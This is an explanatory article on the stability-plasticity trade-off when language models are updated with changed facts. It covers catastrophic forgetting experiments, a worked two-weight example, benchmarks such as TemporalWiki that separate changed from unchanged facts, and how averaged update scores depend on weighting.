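# The stability-plasticity trade-off in updating neural models: keeping old knowledge while learning changed facts

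## What the trade-off is and why neural networks face it

The stability-plasticity trade-off is the difficulty of teaching a neural network something new without damaging what it has already learned. It arises whenever a trained model is updated. In August 2021, for example, the footballer Lionel Messi left Barcelona for Paris Saint-Germain. A language model whose training text ended that spring will complete "Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", which has been wrong since he moved. An update should correct the club without changing the model's answer about his birthplace, Rosario, which is still right. But both answers depend on the same numerical parameters, so training that changes one can easily change the other.

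Messi's birthplace is an unchanged fact, one whose correct answer is the same before and after the update. His club is an updated fact, because its correct answer has changed. New facts, such as the club of a player who made his debut that autumn, were absent from the earlier training text. Updated and new facts together make up the changed facts. Stability is how well a model keeps its performance on unchanged facts, and plasticity is how well it learns changed facts. Either is easy to achieve alone, but it is hard to achieve both in the same network. A model that nobody retrains is perfectly stable, and one trained hard enough on a few hundred sentences about transfers will reproduce them.

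### What a training step does

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The model's input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its answer to which club Messi plays for depends on many weights together rather than on any single one, and most of those weights also affect other answers.

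To adjust the weights, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, checks what probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and computes a loss, a number that is high when those probabilities were low. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size, or learning rate, controls how far. Most of the trouble in updating models arises because the gradient depends only on the batch, so text outside the batch has no influence on the step, however much the model trained on that text earlier.

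A developer first pretrains a language model by repeating this step over an enormous body of text. The developer can then use the same gradient step to train the finished model further in two ways. Continual pretraining keeps training the model to predict the next word, but on new text such as the past year's news. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the answers the developer wants.

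Developers usually track next-word training with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. To calculate it, they average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next word, flip the sign and exponentiate. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random among four candidates. Because perplexity averages over every word, it barely reflects changes in how well the model predicts a single fact. If one word in a thousand drops from a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by less than half a percent.

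### From brain theory to catastrophic forgetting

The two terms come from Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical theories of the brain at Boston University. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates the phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his work of 1980. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked how a system can have "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In one of his examples, adults reach for what they see with a steady aim, but their aim adapts rapidly when an experimenter fits them with inverting prisms. If memory can change that fast when it matters, what stops it from changing just as fast in response to everything else? Grossberg argued that a single cell cannot solve this problem because it cannot detect that an error has occurred, so relevance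 has to be defined for the system as a whole. A weight in a modern network has much the same limitation, since nothing in the gradient for "Messi plays for" marks his birthplace, Rosario, as worth keeping.

Grossberg's own remedy was a two-part network that sorts patterns into categories, described in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986). Carpenter and Grossberg held that the part that learns categories would, on its own, either be too rigid to form new ones or endlessly recode the old ones. The second part detects unfamiliar input and resets the search for a matching category, which lets a novel pattern get its own category. Ordinary gradient training has no counterpart to that detector and writes new material into whatever weights the gradient reaches.

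The extent of this damage was a surprise. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this with arithmetic. They trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two, while still testing it on the first set.

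When a network that had learned the ones addition facts was trained on the twos, it quickly lost the ones. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, and to 1% five trials later. By fifteen trials, the network could not answer any of the ones correctly. The new sums did not contradict the old sums, since one plus seven is eight whatever two plus seven is, so the network lost facts that had not changed. This sharp fall in performance on old material, caused by training on new material, is called catastrophic forgetting.

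A second experiment by the same pair is closer to the case of the footballer. It copied a study of human memory in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it catastrophically, as before. Roger Ratcliff found the same in 1990 across a series of related models. French attributes the forgetting to the networks' single set of shared weights, which also lets them generalise to new inputs.

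Researchers long treated too much plasticity and too much stability as separate subjects. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) argued that the two are opposite ends of one continuum. They placed catastrophic forgetting at one end and entrenchment, in which early learning becomes so fixed that later learning has little effect, at the other. Psychologists had already observed entrenchment in adults, who process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned late.

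Entrenchment in older networks comes from how their units learned. Each unit squashed its output into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, and the training rule multiplied the error by the slope of that curve. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so a unit that outputs 0.99 when it should output 0 hardly learns. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope, known as the Fahlman offset, makes the correction at 0.99 about eleven times as strong. When Mermillod and colleagues added the offset, the advantage of early items disappeared. Without it, the advantage returned and the network also suffered much less catastrophic forgetting. An earlier study had found the early advantage even with the offset, and they could only suggest that a difference in training sets explained the conflicting results. This mechanism does not apply to the output of a language model,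 whose usual loss produces a strong correction when the model gives a wrong answer high probability. The broader pattern does recur, though, in which changing one setting improves learning but weakens retention, or the reverse.

### Two facts and two weights

A model small enough to work by hand has the same problem. It has two weights, and its output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. The weights start at (1, 0). Fact A has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1. Fact B has the input (0.6, 0.8), and the model gives it 0.6, which used to be correct. Then B changes and its correct output becomes −1, while A's stays at 1.

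With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient step is:

new weights = old weights + step size × error × input

The error is the target output minus the actual one, here −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. With a step size of 1, the update adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28) to the weights, which become (0.04, −1.28). Fact B now comes out at 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.8 × (−1.28) = −1, which is exactly right after one step. Fact A now comes out at 0.04 instead of 1, even though the update used only fact B.

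The size of the damage follows a rule:

change in A's output = step size × error on B × overlap of the two inputs

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching input numbers, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Multiplying B's correction by this overlap gives −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96, which is A's entire fall. If the inputs had no overlap, A would not have changed. If B had needed to move only from 0.6 to 0.5, A would have fallen by just 0.06. Significant harm to another output therefore requires both a large correction and overlapping inputs, and updated facts tend to involve both. The model is confidently wrong about Messi's club, so the correction is large, and "Messi plays for" shares much with "Messi was born in". For a real network, the rule holds approximately for small steps, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the two inputs.

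Yet the conflict was avoidable. The weights (1, −2) give A the output 1 and B the output 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

| Weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the update | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.04, −1.28), after one step on B | 0.04 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The step on B missed that solution because it used only B's error. It made the smallest weight change that corrects B, which has length 1.6, whereas (1, −2) is at a distance of 2 from the start. For the same reason, a plain penalty on the size of the weight change would not find (1, −2). Alternating between steps on B and A does find it. A step on A after the step on B restores the first weight to 1 and leaves B with an error of −0.576. Another step on B and another on A reduce that error to about −0.207. Each round leaves 36% of the previous error, the square of the overlap, and the weights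 converge to (1, −2). With more overlap, the same procedure works but takes longer. At an overlap of 0.9, each round would leave 81% of the error.

### Interference and capacity

The example shows one source of the trade-off, interference during training. Weights that satisfy both facts exist, but the updates move the network past them. Larger networks behave the same way. A network trained on one task and then another forgets the first, but the same network learns both when their examples are mixed. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude from this that catastrophic forgetting is not a matter of limited capacity. Developers who can afford it therefore periodically retrain from scratch on all the old and new data.

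Limited capacity is still a second source of the trade-off, and adding one fact to the small model is enough to show this. Let fact C have the input (0, 1) and an output that stays at 0. The starting weights (1, 0) fit all three facts while B was still 0.6. After B changes, fitting A requires the first weight to be 1 and fitting C requires the second to be 0, but those weights still give the old answer for B. No weights fit all three facts, so changing the order of training can't help. The weights with the smallest total squared error are (0.52, −0.64), which get A, B and C all wrong. Fitting all three would require another weight.

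Language models run into this limit. *Forgetting in Language Models* (May 2026) estimates that current models can typically store 2 to 4 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight). To test what happens when that capacity fills up, the researchers trained a model with 6 million parameters, enough to store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes, on 100 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The model could not reach a low loss on both the old text and the fine-tuning data. With a strong penalty for drifting from its old behaviour, it failed on the new data instead. Among models trained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less, but size mattered less than replay, which means mixing old text, or model-generated text in the old style, into the new training text.

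A rough calculation suggests that lack of capacity is an unlikely source of the trade-off when a large model receives a modest batch of corrections. Picking out one name among a million takes about 20 bits, so ten thousand updated facts take 200,000 bits, or the capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 parameters. That is at most 0.01% of a model with a billion parameters. In principle, an updated fact should also need little extra capacity because it replaces an old answer, while a new fact needs capacity of its own. This conclusion probably holds even though the calculation is optimistic. It leaves out the capacity needed to extend an update to paraphrases and consequences of the fact, and it doesn't account for models trained close to saturation, which have little capacity to spare.

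The two sources also cause different patterns of forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes what each predicts when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. If storage is running out, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of stored facts. If overlapping internal representations interfere, the damage should fall mainly on entities similar in meaning to those in the new facts. The paper adds a behavioural explanation that does not depend on either source. Fine-tuning rewards answering every question, so the model drifts towards answering regardless of what it has stored, and the harm should be similar whatever the new facts are about. Synthetic experiments that varied overlap and scale separately pointed to semantic overlap as the cause. This suggests that an update about Messi's club puts a model's knowledge of other footballers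 at more risk than its knowledge of the boiling point of water.

This agrees with older work. In the early 1990s, French proposed that overlap between internal representations causes most catastrophic forgetting, and showed that making them sparser, with fewer units active for each input, reduces it. However, the sparser networks generalised less well to new examples. Other researchers that decade reported that interference disappears once a network has pretrained on a sample from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resemble what the network already handles. Language models are pretrained on a vast sample of a fairly regular domain, yet they still forget. Perhaps pretraining fails to prevent interference for facts in particular, because a model can use the rules of grammar to handle a new sentence but can't work out from regularities in the language which club signed which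 player.

If interference is the main source of the trade-off, the trade-off is a strong tendency of a training method, and a better method might escape it. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in language models trained on sequences of text-classification tasks. It measured stability by how far the score on a task had moved by the end of the sequence from its level just after training on that task, and plasticity by how much training on a task raised its score. In the models' internal representations, the two were negatively related in all 150 configurations, with an average correlation of −0.74. In the models' predictions, the average correlation was only −0.13, and its sign varied from model to model. Classifying text is different from learning facts about footballers, so the results may not carry over. The 150 configurations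 are also far from independent tests, because they share the same ten models.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old material, a network can lose plasticity, meaning that its ability to learn anything new declines over long training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measure this as a fall in how much a model improves on some target text under a fixed training budget, and they find it in language models of up to 314 million parameters. If a developer updates a model every month with that month's transfers, and the model no longer knows about Rosario after the March update, it has forgotten. It has lost plasticity if the same amount of training teaches it fewer transfers at the fiftieth update than at the first, even if it still gets every old answer right.

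The model with two weights can forget, but it cannot lose its ability to learn, because a step of size 1 on an input of length 1 always corrects that input completely, however many updates came before. A network loses that ability only if something weakens the error's effect on the weights, as the flat parts of the S-shaped curve did in the older networks. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) therefore treats loss of plasticity over long task sequences separately from the effects of a single update. Forgetting and loss of plasticity can still occur together in a long series of updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes writing four batches of 500 facts, one after another, into the same bounded part of a model. The score on each new batch fell from 50.9% to 29.7%, and the first batch kept only 31% of its recall.

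### When the old answer has to go

Most research on continual learning, the study of networks that learn from a changing stream of data, deals with sequences of tasks. For example, a network learns to tell zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and is expected to do both at the end. Any drop in accuracy on an earlier task therefore counts as a failure. This assumption doesn't hold when a fact changes, because the old answer becomes wrong. A model that still answers "Barcelona" when asked which club Lionel Messi plays for has fully preserved its earlier performance, but that answer has been incorrect since August 2021.

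Grossberg thought some memories should be replaced. He calls catastrophic forgetting "a good property" in the learning of space and movement, because the internal settings that guided an infant's arm would misguide an adult's. He could assign this kind of learning and the kind that should last to different processing streams in the brain. A language model, however, has to learn both lasting and changeable facts about the same subject, such as Messi's birthplace and his club, and nothing in the form of the two sentences shows which fact can change.

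A remedy therefore has to protect old facts that are still true without reinforcing the outdated versions of facts that have changed. In the small model, alternating between A and B worked because the two were compatible. If the old version of B had also been in the rotation, the model would have had to produce both 0.6 and −1 for the same input. With steps of size 1, the output would have alternated between the two values, and with smaller steps it would have settled somewhere in between, which is wrong for both dates. Old training text contains many outdated sentences, so a developer who mixes in sports reports from 2019 to protect the fact about Rosario is also training the model to say Barcelona.

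The model should also keep the old answer for questions about the past. The answer to "Which club did Messi play for in 2019?" is still Barcelona, so an update should replace Barcelona only as the answer to questions about the present. McCloskey and Cohen's syllable experiment involved a version of this problem. The input included an extra signal showing which list of adjectives the network should answer from, but training on the second list still wiped out the first.

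## Deciding which facts should change and which should stay

To check an update, a developer needs one list of changed facts and another of unchanged ones. Sorting a month of world events by hand would take too long, so researchers compare dated copies of Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database that volunteers and automated programs edit. Wikidata records a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, place of birth, Rosario).

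### Comparing two monthly snapshots

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) automated the comparison in *TemporalWiki*. They took the training text from two consecutive monthly snapshots of English Wikipedia and the test facts from the Wikidata snapshots of the same months.

To build the training text, a program matches articles across the two Wikipedia snapshots. It copies new articles whole. In articles that already existed, it copies any paragraph that shares no sentence with the earlier version. If a paragraph was partly rewritten, it copies only the sentences that differ. Comparing the August and September 2021 snapshots yielded 347 million tokens, about 7.5% of the full snapshot.

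For the test facts, the program compares every triple in the later Wikidata snapshot with the earlier snapshot. It labels a triple "unchanged" if the earlier snapshot contains the identical triple. Otherwise it labels the triple "changed", which includes cases where the earlier snapshot lacks the subject, has the subject without that relation, or lists only other objects for the relation.

People edit Wikidata and Wikipedia separately, so many changed triples have no counterpart in the training text, and a model can't learn them from it. Jang and colleagues therefore kept a changed triple only if the new training text included the subject's article and that article contained the object. For an unchanged triple, the subject's article could come from anywhere in the full snapshot. They then removed triples whose object was longer than five words, and triples in which the subject's name contained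 the object or the reverse, since a model could copy the answer. Finally, they capped any one subject at 1% of the set and any one relation or object at 5%.

| August to September 2021 | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled candidates | 514,017 | 1,209,272 |
| Grounded in an article | 10,133 | 2,329 |
| After filtering | 6,935 | 1,776 |

Jang and colleagues report that most Wikidata triples did not change within the month and that they kept a random 0.1% of the facts. Changed facts still outnumber unchanged ones in their candidate counts, which is possible only if they sampled the unchanged triples alone. In that case, there were about 514 million unchanged triples, and roughly 0.2% of the total had changed.

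Grounding removed 99.8% of the changed candidates. The remaining changes are ones that Wikipedia's editors wrote about promptly, so a good score on them is weak evidence of performance on obscure changes. Grounding is also a loose check, because an article can contain "Rome" without stating that its subject died there.

### Separating updated facts from new ones

*TemporalWiki* puts updated and new facts into a single changed group. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, has separate test sets for 17,474 invariant facts, 924 updated facts and 797 new facts.

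They chose the invariant facts by relation, keeping 28 of the 41 relations in an existing test set whose answers they judged fixed, such as place of birth, and dropping others, such as "works for". The other two sets started from news articles dated May 2020 to April 2021. A program generated questions from each article, and a paid worker picked one about recent information and rewrote it as a sentence with a blank. Annotators then searched the model's original web training text for the answer. If they found a different answer, they labelled the fact updated, as when Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as prime minister. If they found the same answer, they discarded the item. If they found no answer, they labelled the fact new.

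That search shows whether the model had a chance to learn the fact before. Comparing two database snapshots can't show this, because the model may have already learned a triple that was only recently added to Wikidata. The search requires manual work, which is why the updated and new sets are so small.

Combining updated and new facts in one score hides why a model fails. It may still give an old answer, such as "Barcelona", or it may have failed to learn a new one, such as a debutant's club, and these failures may need different remedies. The combined score also depends on how many facts of each kind are in the test set. After ordinary continual pretraining, the model in the 2021 project got 10.17% of the updated facts right and 3.77% of the new ones. At those rates, the same model would score 8.9% on a test set with four-fifths updated facts and 5.1% on one with four-fifths new facts.

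Jang and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because the new items ask for more detail, so it may not show that overwriting a fact is easier than adding one. The gap remained when they compared 67 items from each set that had the same people as answers. One updated item asked who is governor of Minnesota this year, while its new counterpart asked which governor was calling for the evacuation of St. Paul. News text probably repeats the first fact far more often.

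The invariant set leaves out facts that could have changed but did not, such as the club of a footballer who stayed put in the summer of 2021. Those facts are probably most at risk, since interference mainly affects material similar to the new text. A model trained on hundreds of transfers might start naming new clubs even for players who stayed, and a test made up of birthplaces would not detect this error. *TemporalWiki* can include such facts because it labels each triple separately.

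*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) takes its unchanged facts from the same event as its changed ones. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units, or wards, with 3,321. A few wards kept their name and province. They otherwise resemble the changed wards, so they make a good but small control group.

### Dated facts, corrections and deletions

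Jang and colleagues count "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ in 2010" as an invariant fact, whereas "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" becomes an updated fact after any transfer. The label therefore depends on the date in the question, which a bare subject-relation-object triple lacks.

Comparing snapshots can mislabel an outdated fact as unchanged. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *WiDiff* that Wikidata can keep a statement that is no longer true and attach its dates. If it kept Messi's Barcelona years this way after he moved to Paris, the published *TemporalWiki* procedure, which compares only subject, relation and object, would find the Barcelona triple in both snapshots and label it unchanged. A model would then earn credit for stability by keeping the outdated answer. To prevent this, the benchmark's builder has to remove statements whose end date has passed, or turn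 them into questions about the past.

Asking about the same office or club at several dates is safer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers 8,746 changes of office holder and pairs a plain question about each with an "As of" question dated to the new holder's term. Testing stability would also require a question dated to the old holder's term.

Dates can also be too coarse. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides Wikidata facts by quarter. Ronaldo left Juventus for Manchester United in the third quarter of 2021, so either club counts as correct for that quarter. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that learned of the transfer from one that missed it until the following quarter.

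Other database changes don't reflect a change in the world. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) distinguishes real-world changes from corrections and from delayed completion, in which an editor adds something that was already true. If an editor changes John's citizenship from "UK" to "Britain", a snapshot comparison registers a new object even though John is a citizen of the same country. The published examples of changed facts in *TemporalWiki* include a death in September 2021, which is a real event, and Spanish as a language of a work called *Out of Shadows*, which looks like a late addition to the database.

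When something is renamed, both names should count as the same answer. A fact added late is new only if the model's earlier training text lacked it. Corrected errors are harder to classify. When an editor fixes a wrong birthplace, the fact itself hasn't changed, but a model that learned the error needs to change its answer. To keep such facts out of a test of stability, the test should include only unchanged facts that the model answered correctly before the update.

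Dates help to detect facts that were added late. Margatina and colleagues selected facts with a recorded start or end date and sorted them by those dates, so a 2019 transfer that an editor enters in 2022 still falls under 2019. Cortés and colleagues built a tool that extracts each change from Wikidata's full edit history, with its time, editor, comment and previous value. A builder could use it to discard an edit that someone reversed a day later, which a snapshot taken before the reversal would record as a change. The log doesn't establish why an editor made a change, so the builder still has to infer the reason.

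*TemporalWiki* leaves out deleted facts because its program goes through only the later snapshot, which Jang and colleagues list as a limitation. The omission matters because deletions can outnumber updates. For the third quarter of 2021, Margatina and colleagues counted 8,164 unchanged facts, 164 updated, 99 new and 220 deleted. They also found the deleted group hard to interpret, because it is often unclear why a fact disappeared. If a player has retired, the model should still give his old club when asked about the past, but say he has no club now. If the statement was never true, the model should not give it for either period. Vietnam's districts are an unusually clear case, because a correct new address has no district and a model that supplies one is giving an outdated answer.

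### Facts that change because another fact did

When Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023, his league and country of residence changed too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that a model must add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this effect varies greatly. An edit that moved Rome from Italy to France would also change the country the Colosseum is in and many other facts, while one that gave the musician Prince another sibling would change facts about a few relatives.

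To find these facts, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations, listed by hand the relations that depend on each one, and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For example, someone's siblings, aunts and uncles depend on who their mother is. Facts under a dependent relation belong to the changed group, and the subject's other facts should stay as they were. When Messi changes clubs, his league should be recomputed and his birthplace should stay the same. The league still has to come from data, because a transfer between two clubs in the same league doesn't change it.

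The tests also cover facts up to two steps away from the edited one. After an edit adds a sibling for Prince, the model should include that sibling when asked about Prince under his full name, or when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, his label. It should also keep listing his existing siblings. When a relation allows several answers, a test therefore needs to check that the model retains the old ones, and simply labeling the fact "changed" would obscure this.

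The 2023 methods for editing a single fact in a model's weights did poorly on these tests, with average accuracies between 38% and 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better overall. Cohen and colleagues then examined samples of 200 failures, and in at least 68% of each sample the model gave either no answer or a wrong answer other than the original one. A builder should therefore store the old answer next to the new one, to be able to tell whether a failed ripple test means that the old fact persisted or that the edit damaged something.

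How far an update spreads seems to depend on the same overlap that causes forgetting. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients for pairs of related facts, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The higher the cosine, the more likely an update to one fact was to reach the other. In the model with two weights, the overlap of 0.6 between facts A and B is such a cosine, because both inputs have length 1. That overlap ruined A, which should have stayed the same, but if A had depended on B, some change in A would have been correct. Gradient overlap alone can't show which changes are right, so the labels for which facts should change have to come from outside the model.

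An official table from Vietnam's reform lists which old wards went into each new one, so it supplied such labels without handwritten rules. The commune of Ngọc Long kept its name, but its province changed from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang. Because the same place has one unchanged fact and one updated fact, a builder should label each triple rather than each subject.

### Keeping the test sets current

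A label marking a fact as changed or unchanged holds only for a particular pair of dates. A footballer who stayed at his club in 2021 may have moved since, and a test set that still lists him as unchanged will penalise a model that names his new club. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found this mismatch in fixed benchmarks, where models' answers sometimes matched current web results but contradicted the outdated answer key.

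Several test sets avoid this because they can be regenerated. Margatina and colleagues released code that rebuilds their splits by month, quarter or year. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two Wikidata snapshots, as *TemporalWiki* did, but records additions and updates separately. It then checks against the later snapshot that each finished question has one valid answer. WikiRecentChanges, which Phan and Nguyen list among recent test sets, pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 with 2,381 stable ones.

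Refreshing the test facts can make models' scores hard to compare. A changed fact tests an update only if the change happened after the model's training text ended, so models with different cutoffs need different test facts. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid this problem by inventing events for 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models drafted the events, and people checked them for consistency, editing about 35% of the entities.

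Invented events are better for testing how a model learns new facts than how it updates old ones. Zheng and colleagues counted how often the subject and original object of each edited fact appear together on Wikipedia. Only 0.39% of their pairs appear together on 1,000 or more pages, compared with 38.43% in an older set of deliberately false edits, such as one that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. This fits their aim of limiting clashes with existing knowledge. But replacing "Barcelona" as Messi's club is hard partly because so much old text links the two, and their test set contains few facts with such strong links.

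### Keeping the training wording out of the test

If a test item repeats a training sentence, a model can complete it from memory and still fail to answer a question about the same fact. The training text should therefore contain the fact, but the test should word it differently. *TemporalWiki* does this crudely by joining subject, relation and object into a phrase that no article would contain, so it tests models on unnatural text. For a larger, easier set of 11,177 items about recent news, Jang and colleagues machine-translated sentences into German and back and kept those that still contained the answer.

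Zheng and colleagues made their training and test questions more distinct. Their training questions follow fixed templates, while people rewrote every test question in varied forms. The training questions also use relations that the test leaves out, so a model can't pass by learning the format of a particular kind of question. Tests of ripple effects need even more separation. If an article about Messi's transfer also names his new league, a question about the league tests recall, not whether the update spread. The test's builder should therefore mark which dependent facts the training text states outright.

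A question can also reveal its own answer. Phan and Nguyen found 779 items in which the question already contained a renamed ward's new name, and they excluded those items from their comparison of changed and unchanged wards.

The questions for the two groups also need to be similarly difficult. In the 2021 test sets, answers about the invariant facts average 1.3 tokens, while those about the updated and new facts average 9.4 and 8.7. A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer, so answer length may explain part of any gap between the groups.

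## Scoring both groups of facts and averaging the scores

Once a developer has one list of unchanged facts and another of changed ones, the simplest summary of an update is the average of the two scores:

average score = (score on unchanged facts + score on changed facts) / 2

Each group counts for half of the average, however many facts it contains. Jang and colleagues used this average in *TemporalWiki* to compare ways of updating GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their scores are perplexities, so lower is better. The values run into the hundreds because the test items are not natural sentences.

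### Four monthly updates of GPT-2

All the methods start from the same model, a GPT-2 trained on all of Wikipedia as of August 2021. "No update" leaves this model unchanged. The other methods update it four times in a row, once for each month from September to December. "Full snapshot" trains on all of that month's Wikipedia, about 4.6 billion tokens. "Differences only" trains on the new and rewritten passages, about 350 million tokens. The remaining four methods also train on the differences but are designed to protect old knowledge. RecAdam penalises moving the weights away from their starting values, Mix-review mixes in text from the August snapshot, and LoRA and K-Adapter freeze the original weights and train added ones.

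| Method | Hours per update | Unchanged, Sept. | Changed, Sept. | Average, Sept. | Average, Oct. | Average, Nov. | Average, Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 386.16 | 364.82 | 375.49 | 386.49 | 385.53 | 404.56 |
| Full snapshot | 24 | 379.43 | 360.46 | 369.95 | 413.00 | 360.20 | 408.29 |
| Differences only | 2.5 | 409.31 | 284.34 | 346.83 | 373.21 | 416.46 | 378.42 |
| RecAdam | 4 | 358.10 | 253.07 | 305.59 | 341.38 | 388.66 | 378.58 |
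| Mix-review | 6 | 337.59 | 274.91 | 306.25 | 387.71 | 372.68 | 318.72 |
| LoRA | 2 | 386.52 | 332.98 | 359.75 | 365.29 | 386.73 | 384.81 |
| K-Adapter | 2 | 340.47 | 297.39 | 318.93 | 332.35 | 328.86 | 354.10 |

In September, training on the differences alone improved the score on changed facts by about 80 points and worsened the score on unchanged facts by about 23, so the average improved from 375.49 to 346.83. RecAdam and Mix-review did better still because they improved the scores on both groups. The scores on unchanged facts probably improved because further training on Wikipedia text makes a model somewhat better at Wikipedia facts in general, as long as the training does not overwrite them.

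Each month has its own test facts, so a method's scores are best compared with "no update" in the same month. Compared with no update, training on differences raised perplexity on unchanged facts by 6% in September, 15% in October and 33% in November. In November, perplexity improved from 420.52 to 367.72 on changed facts but worsened from 350.54 to 465.20 on unchanged ones, so the average was worse than with no update. The gap on unchanged facts shrank to 10% in December, which does not fit Jang and colleagues' description of forgetting as growing steadily with the number of updates.

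The November result doesn't seem to be caused by the unnatural test strings. Jang and colleagues also trained each model briefly on 500 other facts in the test format, to adapt it to the wording, and scored it again. In November, training on differences still scored worse than no update on both perplexity (144.7 against 139.2) and F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words (3.9 against 5.0).

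The ranking of the methods is less certain. In September, RecAdam had the best average on the raw test strings. After the brief training, it came third on perplexity, and its F1 score of 4.8 was below the 5.1 of the model that wasn't updated. Training on differences alone moved from fourth place to first on both measures. Jang and colleagues put more trust in the raw test because results after the brief training depended heavily on which 500 facts they had drawn.

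Training on full snapshots took about ten times as long as training on the differences and had a worse average perplexity in three of the four months. Over all four months it averaged 387.9, compared with 388.0 for the model that was never updated. Both methods went through the new passages exactly once, but the model learned the changed facts badly from full snapshots. In September its perplexity on those facts was 360.46, barely better than with no update, while training on the differences reached 284.34. Most of a full snapshot is text that the model had already read.

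K-Adapter had the best four-month average, 333.6, with about two hours of training per update. But it led in only two of the months. RecAdam led in September and Mix-review in December. Mix-review's average rose from 306 to 388, then fell to 319. Jang and colleagues give one figure for each method and month and don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the methods rather than chance.

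### Weights and hard items

In September, RecAdam and Mix-review were practically tied, at 305.59 and 306.25. They reached that average in different ways. Mix-review was about 21 points better on unchanged facts and RecAdam about 22 points better on changed ones, and the tie exists only because each group counts for half. With a weight *w* on the unchanged facts, the average becomes:

weighted average = *w* × unchanged + (1 − *w*) × changed

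The September test set has 6,935 unchanged facts and 1,776 changed ones. If every fact counts equally, the weight on unchanged facts, *w*, is 0.796, and RecAdam scores 336.7 while Mix-review scores 324.8. The order of the two methods reverses when *w* rises above about 0.52.

The weighting also affects whether updating the model appears to help at all. In September, training on differences was clearly better than no update when the two groups had equal weight. When every test fact counted equally, no update was slightly better, at 381.8 against 383.8 (lower is better).

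Equal weights are a convention, and the counts in the test set are a by-product of filtering, so neither weighting has much justification beyond convenience. Weighting by the shares in Wikidata itself, where roughly 0.2% of facts changed that month, would also be a mistake. Even slight forgetting would then outweigh almost any gain on changed facts, although people presumably ask about a footballer's new club far more often than about an average fact in Wikidata. The weights should reflect how often users ask about each kind of fact and how much harm a wrong answer does. A developer could estimate how often users ask from logs of their questions. Without such logs, the developer should report the range of weights over which a method stays ahead.

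Within each group, Jang and colleagues computed a perplexity for every fact and took the arithmetic mean, which lets hard facts dominate. Suppose a group has two facts, with perplexities of 10 and 1,000. If the harder fact's perplexity falls by a tenth, to 900, the mean falls by 50. If the easier fact's perplexity falls by half, to 5, the mean falls by only 2.5, even though the model has doubled the probability it gives to the right answer.

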